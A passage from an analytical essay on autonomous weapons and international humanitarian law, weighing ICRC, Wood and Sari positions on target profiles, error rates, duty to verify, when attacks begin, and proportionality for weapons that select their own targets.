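| Lorries attacked, on average | 3.6 | about 20 |
| Share of attacks that hit launchers | about 83% | about 8% |

The weapon and its profile are the same in both areas, and only the surroundings differ. If *L* is the number of launchers, *C* the number of lorries, *r* the rate of correct matches and *f* the rate of false ones, the share of attacks that hit launchers is *rL* / (*rL* + *fC*). With the rates above, the software is 45 times as likely to match a launcher as a lorry, so most attacks hit lorries once lorries outnumber launchers by more than 45 to 1.

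Moyes makes the same point about the weapon that responds to engine heat, whose chance of hitting a military vehicle depends on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. So nobody can say whether a profile is good enough without knowing roughly what the area contains. The commander needs an estimate of both the civilian traffic and the enemy's launchers.

Suppose a stricter threshold cut the match rates to 70% for launchers and 0.2% for lorries. In the second area, the average number of lorries hit would fall from 20 to 2, and the share of attacks that hit launchers would rise to about 41%. In the first area, though, the weapon would miss six launchers instead of two.

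Repeated passes increase the risk of a false match. If a circling weapon had an independent 2% chance of mistaking a particular lorry for a launcher each time it flew over, the chance of at least one mistake in ten passes would be about 18%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a lorry that resembles a launcher may match on every pass and most others never. The real figure is therefore probably between 2% and 18%.

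In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a drone that recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but attacks one in ten of the school buses it detects. He argues that a commander could still use it lawfully with suitable limits, such as launching it at night, keeping it at least 500 feet from schools and fitting a smaller warhead if civilians might be near the armoured vehicles.

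Keeping the drone away from schools, where the buses usually stand at night, reduces how many buses it encounters and therefore attacks. Launching at night means that any bus it hits will probably be empty, although the drone is no better at telling a bus from an armoured vehicle. Both limits depend on local knowledge and would fail if, for example, the authorities were using school buses to evacuate a town after dark.

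### Military by nature or military by use

Error rates matter only if the class itself consists of lawful targets. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, proposes a treaty rule that would allow autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, and not objects that become military objectives through their location, purpose or use.

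The ICRC's main reason is that the status of other objects can change between activation and strike. A civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while that use lasts, and a hotel only while troops are staying in it. A tank's contribution to the enemy's war effort is much more stable. To classify an object by its purpose, people have to work out what the enemy intends to do with it, and the clues vary too much to write into a general profile.

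The ICRC also argues that objects that are military by nature are easier to recognise. The sound and movement of an enemy submarine are unlikely to match those of a merchant ship. By contrast, a profile of utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers would also fit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The weapon could kill those civilians even if its recognition software worked perfectly, because the trucks differ only in who is using them.

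The restriction would do little to hinder attacks on bridges and buildings, since people can choose a particular one in advance and send a weapon that doesn't select targets itself. It would matter much more for vehicles. Wood notes that shortages have led both Russia and Ukraine to use civilian vehicles for supply, for assaults and for evacuating the wounded. Under the ICRC's rule, no autonomous weapon could search for any of them. That would be a military disadvantage, but the same facts support the rule, since a van carrying ammunition can look exactly like one carrying casualties.

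Even if target profiles were restricted to objects that are military by nature, some matches might not be lawful targets. A wrecked tank, for example, may no longer be one, because destroying it offers no military advantage. Recognition errors would also remain possible. Wood mentions anti-tank weapons that respond to sound or ground vibration. Their intended class of target is entirely lawful, but the profile is so broad that they may also attack heavy farm or construction machinery.

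Wood and the ICRC disagree about whether a commander may use a weapon that is expected to make such mistakes. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against troop carriers if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. Wood thinks the commander may lawfully use the weapon if destroying the enemy's armour is critical, no available weapon is more discriminating, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.

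In the second of the two launcher areas, the attack would probably be unlawful on either view, since about 20 lorries would be a heavy loss relative to two launchers. The first area is harder to judge. Wood would weigh the loss of three or four lorries against the destruction of 18 launchers, as he would weigh damage to lorries that happened to be parked beside a launcher. The ICRC's reasoning would rule out the attack because lorries could be expected to set off strikes.

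One weakness in Wood's comparison is that the law accepts some incidental harm from an attack on a military objective, but here the weapon selects and hits the lorry itself. The difficulty with the ICRC's position is that almost any profile will occasionally produce a false match if enough civilian vehicles are nearby. The position therefore depends heavily on how likely a mistake must be before a commander should "reasonably" expect it.

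### Profiles of people

The ICRC also wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. In August 2026 it proposed wording for the UN group's draft, which then contained neither this ban nor the restriction to objectives by nature. The ban would cover weapons designed or used to be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any other weapon with a target profile that represents people. It would not cover a weapon that recognises tanks, even though an attack on a tank will often kill the crew.

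The legal case for the ban again starts from how quickly a target's status can change. A lawful target who surrenders or is wounded can become a protected person within seconds, and the ICRC doubts that any profile could capture all the signs of such a change. Critics go further and argue that autonomous weapons can't comply with the principle of distinction at all. Wood answers that they misread the principle, which governs attacks, not weapons. Rifles and bombs can't tell combatants from civilians either. On this view, a weapon's weaknesses limit where commanders may use it but do not make it unlawful everywhere.

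The disagreement looks different for each group of people.

**Soldiers in uniform.** Wood argues that distinguishing soldiers from civilians in a conventional war mostly means recognising combat dress, and that machines can already do this. Moyes doubts that any marker of combatant status is reliable enough where civilians are also present. He adds that software might pick up other markers, such as age, sex or race, from biased training data. People have already used such crude markers. Moyes recalls the suggestion, in assessments of American drone strikes, that men of military age could be presumed to be combatants.

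**Soldiers who surrender.** The ICRC points out that there is no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. In sensor data, a soldier putting down a rifle might also resemble one about to shoulder it. Wood replies that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so attackers don't have to guess what a soldier intends, and that a machine can recognise raised hands or a dropped weapon.

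He is right about the legal standard, but his evidence that machines can meet it is weaker. He cites reports that certain South Korean sentry systems recognise several signs of surrender, but he gives no error rates. Those systems are fixed guns, so the reports show little about whether a small drone approaching a trench at speed could recognise surrender.

**Wounded soldiers.** The law protects people who are incapable of defending themselves because of wounds or sickness, if an attacker should recognise this. Wood stresses that what an attacker should recognise depends on the information available. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and see injuries, but a pilot strafing the same trench can't, and the law doesn't require the pilot to recognise that soldiers there are wounded. Wood applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, so the law would require less recognition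 when a weapon has poor sensors.

This creates a bad incentive, because a commander could escape a duty by choosing a weapon with worse sensors. Wood partly answers this by saying that a system's limits excuse no one and restrict where commanders may use it. He also accepts that a weapon certain to kill every enemy soldier would be unlawful, since the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC sees this danger above all in swarms, which could strike many people who are already out of the fight.

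**Civilians who take part in hostilities.** Civilians lose protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether an act counts as direct participation can depend on motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft can count if the thief wants to help the enemy, but not if the motive is private gain. A camera may record the same movements in both cases.

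Wood concedes that many forms of participation, such as acting as a lookout or directing mortar fire by phone, are hard to detect. He proposes that a weapon treat each person as a civilian until it detects that person using a weapon against friendly troops or protected people. Human soldiers facing fighters without uniforms often have to wait in the same way. This rule would prevent many wrongful attacks, but not all. In a town where many people carry guns, for example, a shopkeeper firing at looters is using a weapon against civilians without taking part in the war.

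### The command centre example

Wood uses a hypothetical case to argue that a weapon that targets people can be the better choice. An enemy command centre in a city is occupied mostly by soldiers, but usually also by five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. Wood supposes that the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. The alternative is a small armed drone that recognises combat dress very reliably and weapons less reliably. It would probably kill all the soldiers, and also three to five civilians because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

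Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be lawful too. Attackers would normally even be obliged to choose the drone, since they have to minimise harm to civilians. Critics could object that the bomb kills the cleaner as a side effect, whereas the drone picks the cleaner as a target. Wood answers that the commander directs both weapons at the command centre. The drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense, so the only attack is the commander's.

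That answer works only if the whole operation counts as a single attack. The ICRC counts each selection of a person as a separate attack, and on that view the shot at the cleaner is an attack on a civilian. Wood's drone also fits poorly with his own point about survivors, because he expects it to kill every soldier in the building and describes no ability to recognise surrender.

The surroundings in the example are also favourable, because people have chosen one building in which nearly everyone is a soldier. In the street outside, where civilians might outnumber soldiers by hundreds to one, the same drone with the same profile could kill mostly civilians, just as the launcher-hunting weapon hits mostly lorries in the second area. Wood acknowledges that such a weapon needs tight geographical limits. His example makes it plausible that the drone would sometimes do less harm than a bomb, but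 only where a commander already knows who is in a building and can keep the drone inside it.

Some arguments for a ban do not depend on how distinction applies to a particular attack. The ICRC is asking for a new rule in addition to existing law, partly because weapons built to find people in war could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Moyes argues that a weapon with a target profile of people dehumanises soldiers as well as civilians, because it reduces a person to a few measurements and kills on that basis. His objection would apply even to a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

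## Whether a target can be verified before the weapon has found it

A target profile describes a kind of object, but the law requires attackers to check the particular object they are going to attack. Staff can check a bridge before launch, but when a commander sends a drone to search for air-defence radars, there is no particular radar to check yet. Lawyers disagree about whether the commander can still fulfil the duty before launch, or whether part of it is left to the machine after launch.

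### The duty to verify

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, the people who plan an attack or decide to launch it must "do everything feasible to verify" its target. They have to check that it is a military objective and that no other rule in the treaty protects it. The same duty exists in customary law, the unwritten law that states accept as binding, so it also applies to states that have not joined the treaty.

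When states negotiated the treaty, Switzerland and Austria thought only senior commanders could realistically carry out such duties. Sari finds that most states now take a wider view. Under the British manual, responsibility depends on whether a person has any discretion over how to carry out the attack, so it can extend to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. An officer who sets a drone's search area would probably have that discretion.

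The word "feasible" limits this duty to what is practicable. The negotiators rejected a draft that would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that targets are military, because they considered an absolute duty unrealistic. An attacker who makes every feasible check and still hits a civilian object has therefore not broken this rule. Commanders may consider the danger to troops who would have to collect more information, and other demands on scarce reconnaissance aircraft.

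States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be. According to Sari, Norway requires that a target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith and rules out attacks based on mere speculation. Under the much stricter standard in an ICRC commentary on the treaty, attackers should seek more information even if their doubt is slight. Sari thinks no fixed level can be right, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

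In the earlier illustration of a weapon that searches for missile launchers, about 83% of the weapon's matches in the area with few lorries were launchers, which would meet Norway's standard. In the area with many lorries, the share was 8%, or 41% with a stricter match threshold, and neither would be enough.

The duty to verify a target continues until the attack. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require staff to keep reassessing a target against current intelligence, even when it is on an approved list.

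### Four parts of verification

The treaty does not list the steps of verification, but Sari derives four from its wording, its drafting history and military practice. Attackers gather information about a possible target, assess how reliable the information is, and decide whether the target is a military objective in law. They also establish that the object they are about to hit is the one they have checked, which Sari calls individuation. If a photograph taken in the morning shows a missile launcher, individuation means making sure in the afternoon that the vehicle in the sights is that launcher and not a lorry.

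For the bridge, staff can do all four before launch, as long as they keep the information current. For a drone that searches for radar signals, as the Harpy does, the work divides as follows:

| Part of the duty | What people can do before activation | What remains for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Find out which radars the enemy uses and record their signals | Detect the signals present in the area |
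| Assessing reliability | Check the signal library and set how close a match must be | Compare each signal with the library |
| Legal characterisation | Decide that the enemy's air-defence radars are military objectives | Nothing, according to Sari |
| Individuation | Nothing, because nobody has found a particular radar | Establish that this signal comes from one of those radars |

The machine does a larger share of the task if it has to recognise targets by their appearance and track them until impact, as the search weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 does.

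Sari's entry for legal characterisation is open to question. Even an air-defence radar is a military objective only while attacking it offers a military advantage. If friendly troops capture an enemy radar after the drone's launch and leave it switched on, it still belongs to the approved type and matches the profile, but destroying it no longer offers any advantage. Sari cites a warning by the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven that commanders can't rely only on abstract categories. Some of the legal characterisation may therefore also remain open at activation. This strengthens Sari's case that the duty continues after launch, but it also leaves more of the legal assessment to the machine than he acknowledges.

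### Two arguments about activation

The ICRC argues that people must complete the legal assessment before they activate the weapon:

1. Only people can determine whether an attack is lawful. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people can't delegate this judgement to them.
2. Once active, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so people can make the judgement only before activation.
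3. An attack begins at activation.
4. At activation, users must therefore be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active.

The ICRC adds that users can make such an assessment only under strict limits on the weapon's targets, area and duration.

Sari argues that nobody can complete the duty at activation:

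1. The duty concerns the particular object that the weapon will strike.
2. It continues until that object has a classification.
3. At activation, nobody knows which object that will be.
4. Part of the duty therefore remains after activation.
5. Nothing in the treaty reserves that part to people, so a machine may carry it out if it can do so well enough.

On both views, the people who use the weapon remain legally responsible.

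### Whether the duty concerns one object

The treaty's wording supports Sari, because it requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked". Draft rules that the ICRC published in 1958 also support Sari. They required a target to belong to a category of recognised military importance and to be "duly identified", so belonging to a category was not enough.

Another article of the treaty prohibits attacks that are not directed at a "specific military objective". *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) reports that some people read this phrase as including a class of targets, while others insist that, for autonomous weapons, it must mean one specific target. On the broader reading, a commander who sends a drone against a type of radar might already have a specific objective.

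This would not settle verification, though. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van, as Sari points out in an article for the Lieber Institute, so someone or something still has to tell them apart.

Sari also relies on military manuals. The US manual requires attackers to confirm that the object is the intended target, the Norwegian manual requires a planned attack on a person to locate "the right person", and the Danish manual extends verification to anything that could provide information about the particular object. These passages show that checking a category is not enough. But "the intended target" and "the right person" fit best where people have already chosen the target, so they are weaker evidence about weapons that select targets themselves.

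He finds further support in three judgments on the wars in the former Yugoslavia:

- In the *Strugar* case (2005), the judges considered the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik. They did not accept the bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls, and found no credible intelligence that the target was military.
- In *Dragomir Milošević* (2009), a Bosnian Serb general argued that attacks in Sarajevo were lawful because of the kind of zone in which they took place. The appeal judges held that attackers must distinguish between civilian and military targets case by case.
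- In *Karadžić* (2019), the appeal judges asked what an attacker could reasonably have believed about the use of the object, given the information available at the time.

The judgments make it hard to defend an attack by saying that the area was generally military. They are weaker evidence that a commander can't reliably assess a narrow class of radars in advance. None of the attacks involved an autonomous weapon, and criminal courts review particular incidents, so they ask about particular targets. The *Karadžić* test also gives the ICRC some support, because it depends on what a person contemplating the attack could reasonably believe. If the weapon finds the radar, there may be nobody who has any belief about that radar when the strike happens.

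### When an attack begins

The treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary but doesn't specify when they begin. In a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) describe two ways to decide this.

One approach is to ask when a person or object comes into direct danger. With a mine, this might be when a soldier lays it or when a vehicle approaches. With an autonomous weapon, it might be when the weapon selects an object, or earlier, when it identifies the object as a possible target. It might even be at activation, because everything in the weapon's area could be in danger from then on.

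The other way is to look for the act that triggers the attack. The 1996 protocol on mines prohibits their "indiscriminate use" and counts placing them as use. The closest equivalent to placing a mine is activating an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC cites the protocol in support of its position. Boulanin and colleagues mention a possible exception for a weapon that people activate far from its target area and that starts searching only when it gets there.

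In a 2019 paper that Boulanin and colleagues quote, the United States questioned whether activation is the right moment, since a single firing might be only part of an attack and merely activating a weapon might not be an attack.

The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a target as an attack that began at activation, which has some odd results. If a drone strikes three radars in turn, three attacks began at the same moment, before anyone could know there would be three. If the drone finds nothing, it's unclear whether there was an attack. The ICRC also defends this starting point partly by saying that it fits the requirement for human assessment, which is possible only before activation, so the starting point can't serve as independent evidence for that requirement.

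If the attack instead begins only when the drone selects a radar, it may begin hours after the last human decision. Planners' duties apply earlier, but it seems strange to say that a commander who has released a weapon to find and destroy radars has not yet begun an attack.

Whether an attack begins at activation or at target selection matters less for verification than the dispute over it implies. The treaty also obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A check during the drone's flight therefore helps to fulfil the duty to cancel if the attack begins at activation, and is part of verification before the attack if it begins at selection. In both cases, it is unresolved whether a person has to make that check.

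### Who may make the check

The treaty places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which the ICRC takes as one of several signs that the law requires human assessment. Sari replies that the phrase identifies who has the duty, not what tools they may use to fulfil it. He also reads the French version as not limited to human beings, but this adds little because he accepts that the law imposes its obligations on people. His point about tools is stronger, since commanders have long used instruments to identify targets.

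Bruun and colleagues report that the United States and the United Kingdom see nothing in the rules that prevents heavy reliance on machines, provided that attacks reflect human agency and people remain accountable. Other states and the ICRC hold that some rules require judgements that nobody can reduce to technical indicators. Better technology would not necessarily end this disagreement. It would shrink any technical limits, but even a perfect machine could not replace human judgement if the law itself requires it.

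The presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt is a good test. Some lawyers argue that only people can doubt. Sari answers that a weapon complies with this presumption if it holds fire whenever a match falls below a suitable threshold. At a workshop that Bruun and colleagues held with 27 legal experts in 2022, at least most participants agreed that programmers might be able to encode doubt this way, but they wanted it as an additional safeguard, not a replacement for human judgement.

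Sari's answer works only if the match score reflects the real uncertainty. As the launcher illustration showed, most matches can be wrong even though the software rarely mistakes a lorry for a launcher. If civilian traffic increased, a weapon with a fixed threshold would keep attacking, and its match scores would not reflect the greater uncertainty. The people who set the threshold would have to allow for such changes, or the weapon would need some way to detect them.

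Sari also objects that the ICRC can't separate technical tasks from legal ones. When a drone compares a signal with its library, it gathers information and assesses its reliability, both of which are part of the legal duty. However, the ICRC's position is more defensible than this suggests, because it also requires people to judge whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful. On this view, the drone can compare signals, but a person must decide whether a match is adequate evidence in that area on that day.

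For a simple radar hunt, the two sides would therefore divide the work between people and machines in much the same way. They disagree mainly about situations that people can't assess in advance. Under the ICRC's approach, the commander must narrow the mission or not launch. Sari would also allow the launch if the weapon could make the remaining assessments to the standard that the law requires of people.

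### Whether every autonomous weapon would be unlawful

Sari's strongest objection combines his account of the duty with the ICRC's ban on delegation. Together, they would require people to make every legal determination before activation, including one about the particular object to be struck. Nobody can make that determination about an object the weapon has not yet found, so no autonomous weapon could be lawful, not even a Phalanx gun that fires by itself at an incoming missile.

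Sari cites Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because automated systems can't exercise the discretion that the law of armed conflict requires. The ICRC wants to ban only those that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest. The UN group's draft of June 2026 likewise prohibited some systems and regulated others, which would make little sense if all of them were already illegal.

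This means the ICRC needs to explain how a person can verify an unknown target. Lieblich and Benvenisti could still be right, since states can misjudge what existing law implies.

The ICRC's best reply would be that a person can verify an object without knowing which one it is. Suppose patrols and intelligence have established that, in a certain area of sea, only enemy warships carry the radar that triggers a weapon. The commander doesn't know which ship the weapon will hit, but has good grounds to believe it will be a warship. If everything that can trigger the weapon is a lawful target, whatever the weapon strikes will be one too. The machine then doesn't have to make any legal distinction that people haven't already made.

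This reply also explains why the ICRC proposes limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, keeping the weapons away from civilians, and restricting the area and duration of their use. These restrictions reduce what can trigger a strike and what can change before it. But a warship might still surrender with its radar on, so the ICRC also calls for supervision by a person who can intervene and deactivate the weapon.

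In the Lieber Institute article, Sari accuses the ICRC of contradicting itself. Its position paper says that attackers may not classify objects as military objectives in advance, because they must keep validating each target. Yet it also expects commanders to assess every possible strike when the weapon is activated. The accusation is only partly fair, because the sentence about advance classification makes an exception, "to some extent", for objects that are military by nature. The ICRC thinks autonomous weapons should attack only those objects.

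A greater weakness is how much certainty the ICRC demands. It says users must "ensure" that all possible strikes comply with the law, although the treaty's negotiators rejected that word for the duty to verify. The position paper softens this by referring to reasonably foreseeable changes, but it doesn't specify how small the risk of a wrong target must be. The reply is convincing for the warships, where almost nothing else could trigger the weapon, but much less so for a weapon that recognises vehicles by their shape on a busy road, where people can't rule out mistakes in advance.

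### Three ways to handle what remains

Sari sees three ways to handle any assessment that remains after activation. Suppose the drone detects a radar signal that matches its library, but the radar stands beside a school.

The drone could refer the decision back to a person, but it would need to send enough sensor data for that person to recognise both the radar and the school. In the meantime, the radar may switch off or move, and the enemy may jam the link. If a person has to approve every target, the weapon also loses much of the speed and independence that made it useful.

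States disagree about whether such a link is necessary. According to Boulanin and colleagues, some argue that the duty to cancel unlawful attacks requires people to be able to supervise the weapon and intervene. Others object that this could make ordinary fire-and-forget missiles unlawful, because nobody can recall them after launch. They also doubt that a human supervisor adds much when fighting happens at machine speed.

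The drone could instead make the assessment itself. Sari would allow a machine to carry out all four parts of verification if it can do so with the required certainty and the military benefit outweighs any likely harm to civilians. But people must show beforehand that its performance will hold in the area where they use it, which is easier if it has to recognise a radar signal than the shape of a vehicle. The school also raises the issue of proportionality, and Sari reports near-universal agreement that present AI systems can't make that judgement.

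Even a capable machine would not always be a lawful choice. Sari accepts that, other things being equal, people must make a check themselves if doing so is feasible and more reliable than leaving it to the machine. The ICRC adds that a commander can't excuse a missing precaution by pointing to the weapon's speed. If another weapon would allow a person to intervene in time, the commander may have to use that one.

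Finally, the drone could break off its attack whenever a strike would require a judgement it can't make. Here, it would leave the radar alone because of the school. This is technically the least demanding option, but it could make the weapon almost useless in inhabited areas. Sari points out that the drone would have to hold fire for civilian property as well as for civilians, since expected harm to either requires a proportionality assessment. An enemy could exploit this by placing radars next to houses.

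The drone must also detect the problem before it can break off. A drone that senses only radio signals would not notice the school and would attack. Requiring the drone to confirm that the surroundings are clear before it attacks would be safer, but it would need better sensors and would abandon more attacks on lawful targets. It would abandon fewer of these attacks if the commander sent it to open sea or empty desert, provided someone has checked that the area is empty.

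## What commanders must know when they do not know the target

When commanders can't study a target in advance, they have to rely on what they know about everything else in the area, which is much easier in some places than in others. A commander who sends a drone to hunt for radars over an empty desert, for example, depends on the desert being empty now and staying empty until the drone has finished.

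### Four kinds of knowledge

Before launch, a commander can know something about the target, about the area and the people in it, about how the weapon will behave there, and about how long each of these facts will stay true. The attack on the bridge and the hunt for radars make very different demands:

| Knowledge of | Attack on the bridge | Hunt for radars |
|---|---|---|
| The target | Which bridge it is, what crosses it and why that matters | Only the type of radar and its usual signals |
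| The area | What stands beside the bridge and who goes there | Who and what might be near a radar anywhere in the search area |
| The weapon | Whether the missile will reach its coordinates | Which signals will trigger an attack, and what else might produce them |
| How long the facts last | Until the missile lands | Until the drone has struck, returned or shut down, perhaps hours later |

The less commanders know about the target, the more they must know about the items in the other three rows. The ICRC expects users to understand the weapon's sensors and target profile, its possible errors, and the effects of darkness, weather and enemy deception. It compares this to ordinary guided bombs, whose crews have to know whether a bomb steers by satellite or by laser because an enemy can falsify satellite signals and can block a laser with smoke. The ICRC considers activating an autonomous weapon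 without knowing what else could trigger it to be an indiscriminate attack.

If no civilians are nearby, good knowledge of the area can make up for almost everything the commander doesn't know about the target, as in the earlier example of a sea where only enemy warships could trigger the weapon. Knowing the weapon well isn't enough by itself, because the weapon in the missile launcher example hit mostly launchers in one area and mostly lorries in another while running the same software.

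Commanders who know the area and the weapon can rule out some possibilities, but this knowledge does not reveal anything about the specific object the weapon will hit, such as whether a radar's crew has just surrendered.

### Open sea, a front line and a city

*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) offers a set of fictional cases for examining these problems. The UN's disarmament research institute published it for governments to use in exercises. One of its general questions is what a commander needs to know before deploying an autonomous weapon, though it gives no legal conclusions. Most of the scenarios involve a war between two invented states, Alpha and Beta, and each lists favourable, adverse and uncertain versions of conditions such as weather, intelligence and civilian presence.

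In the open-sea scenario, Beta's missile boats approach an Alpha convoy near some shoals. In the favourable version, the little civilian traffic keeps well away from the convoy, so Alpha could define an area in which almost any fast boat is hostile. In the adverse version, radar contacts emerge from the shoals and nobody can tell whether they are missile boats or fishing vessels. Beta has a harder task than Alpha, because three merchant ships are sailing in close formation with the escorts and supply ships it wants to sink. The first successful strike may also put survivors in the water, whom the law protects, so even a commander who knew the area perfectly at launch would no longer know who was in it.

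In the front-line scenario, Alpha's troops have to break through 500 metres of trenches and bunkers in the mountains. There are no civilians there, and the nearest settlement is hours away. The absence of civilians removes most of the difficulty with proportionality, but it doesn't settle whether every soldier there is a lawful target. In the uncertain version, there may be a small military medical post among the trenches, with wounded soldiers close to others who are still fighting. Fog makes it harder for sensors to tell them apart.

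In the city case, Beta has a command post somewhere in three adjacent apartment buildings, with infantry on the middle floors and an anti-armour team above them. The commander knows more about the enemy here than in most radar hunts, including which buildings to attack and what kinds of unit are inside. But in the adverse version, civilians are on the lower floors, and a clinic and a market are close enough for a strike to affect them. In the uncertain version, nobody can confirm which of the middle floors have civilians on them. To make up for this, the commander would need an almost continuous picture of the inside of the buildings, and with that picture would rarely need a machine to choose the target.

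Uncertain conditions can be harder to handle than known adverse ones. Staff who know that families are on the second floor can keep the weapon away from that floor, but if they know only that families might be on any floor, the only limit that will work is to keep the weapon out of the building.

### The reasonable commander

The law judges commanders by what they could reasonably have expected, not by how the attack turned out. In the 2003 case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers often call this the "reasonable commander" standard.

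In his Lieber Institute article, Trumbull applies the same idea to autonomous weapons. Commanders have to make reasonable assessments in good faith, based on what they know or should know at the time. They do not need certainty, and they are not automatically liable for every civilian an attack harms.

For an attack on a bridge, a court could ask whether the commander should have known about the bus stop beside it. If the commander only set conditions for a weapon, the court would have to examine those conditions, for example by asking whether the choice of area, target profile and duration was reasonable given what the staff knew about civilian traffic and the weapon's performance in similar terrain.

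Suppose two commanders send the same type of drone to search the same valley on different days, and each drone destroys a family's car. The first commander had confirmed that morning that a landslide blocked the only road, but the family had found an unmapped forest track. The second had assumed that the valley was empty because the map showed no villages. Neither commander knew about the traffic, but the second could have found out, so only the first has a good defence.

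The standard depends on a shared sense of what competent commanders do, but few commanders have experience with weapons that search for their own targets. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), published by the US Army War College, proposes four principles to fill this gap: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Planners and operators would need special training, since experience with artillery or bombs would not be enough. Orders would state which level of command may release each weapon. Staffs would set limits for each mission, and units would investigate any attack on an unintended target.

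These principles would make the standard stricter over time. A trained commander can't easily plead ignorance of how the weapon works, and each investigation that the forces share adds to what the next commander should know. Deveraux also proposes that a lawful planning process by certified staff should by itself count as the "appropriate" human judgement that US policy requires. That is too generous, because certified staff can follow every step and still approve a search area far too large for what they know about the people living there.

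### The American view of unknown targets

The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts, gives the clearest official account of how a commander might lawfully attack unknown targets. It distinguishes three uses of autonomy in a weapon: helping to hit a target that a person has chosen, giving a person information for choosing one, and attacking targets that the commander "did not know of" when activating it. The United States (2020) repeated this division.

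The paper has two main examples of attacks on unknown targets. In one, a commander expects rocket attacks on a base and switches on a system that shoots down whatever rockets arrive. In the other, a commander expects enemy tanks and lays anti-tank mines in a mountain pass. According to the United States, both commanders can comply with the law even though neither has a particular rocket or tank in mind:

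- *Distinction.* The commander must intend to attack potential military objectives, such as incoming rockets, and the weapon must select them reliably enough. Alternatively, the area itself may be a military objective, and the commander can direct the weapon against the area.
- *Proportionality.* The commander compares the risk to civilians from activating the weapon with the military advantage expected from activating it. If the system fires only at rockets, and its shells destroy themselves in flight when they miss, the risk may be very small.
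- *Precautions.* Even if the risk is acceptable, the commander must take further feasible steps to reduce it, such as warning civilian aircraft, monitoring the system or using weapons that deactivate themselves.

The United States adds that a weapon able to single out enemy forces as they enter an area might be more discriminating than a minefield or artillery fire. The law might then require its use as a precaution.

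This reasoning and the long record of ships' defensive guns are both convincing for defence against rockets, but they give less support to a drone that searches a wide area. Someone who lays mines in a pass doesn't know which tank will come, but knows exactly where the mines will explode and can study that ground in advance. The drone's commander doesn't know the target or the place. The paper itself warns that if developers design and test a weapon to hit targets that people have chosen, using it to find unknown targets might create unanticipated problems.

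### Proportionality without a particular target

To judge proportionality, a commander has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the expected military advantage, and both depend on which object the weapon hits. Trumbull imagines a weapon that circles for 24 hours over 100 square miles, looking for enemy tanks. If it finds one in an open field where fighting is under way, there will probably be no civilians nearby, but striking the same type of tank as it drives through a town might kill many. The commander doesn't know at launch which will happen.

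The commander must also count reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, however distant or delayed. In another scenario by Persi Paoli and colleagues, Alpha hunts a submarine near an undersea cable that serves several countries. A torpedo that cut the cable would disrupt communications in neutral states, even if there were no civilians for miles.

The ICRC points out that the military advantage of destroying identical objects can also change as the war develops. Destroying a radar that covers tomorrow's flight path may save several aircrews. If headquarters cancels the flight an hour after the drone's launch, destroying the radar may bring very little advantage, but the drone will still attack it.

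Some states ease this problem by judging the advantage of an attack as a whole instead of its separate parts. This makes sense for a radar hunt, because the aim may be to open a gap in the air defences, which destroying any single radar would not achieve. A commander can estimate the value of such a gap before launch. Civilian harm is harder to judge for a whole class of radars, because it depends on where each one stands.

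An example shows why it matters what the commander adds up. Suppose a radar is equally likely to be in any of eight places. Seven are in open country, where a strike would harm no civilians. The eighth is beside an apartment block, where a strike would kill 16 civilians. Suppose a reasonable commander would accept up to five civilian deaths to destroy this radar, although the law sets no such number.

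The average over the eight places is two deaths, well below five. If the commander weighs the overall risk of activating the drone, as the American paper appears to allow, the launch is proportionate. The ICRC requires every possible strike to be lawful, so the one place beside the apartment block rules the launch out. In practice the two approaches would often lead to the same result, because the United States also requires feasible precautions. Staff who know about the block could probably exclude it from the search area. The results differ if staff know that one of the places is dangerous but can't find out which.

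The ICRC's approach is better here. If averages were enough, a commander could lawfully send the drone on a mission in which it destroys a radar beside an apartment block and kills 16 people, even though no commander could lawfully order that attack directly. The drone would be doing exactly what the commander sent it to do, unlike an ordinary bomb that malfunctions and hits an apartment block. The law's acceptance of ordinary bombs, despite such malfunctions, therefore doesn't justify relying on averages.

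### Ways to limit the harm in advance

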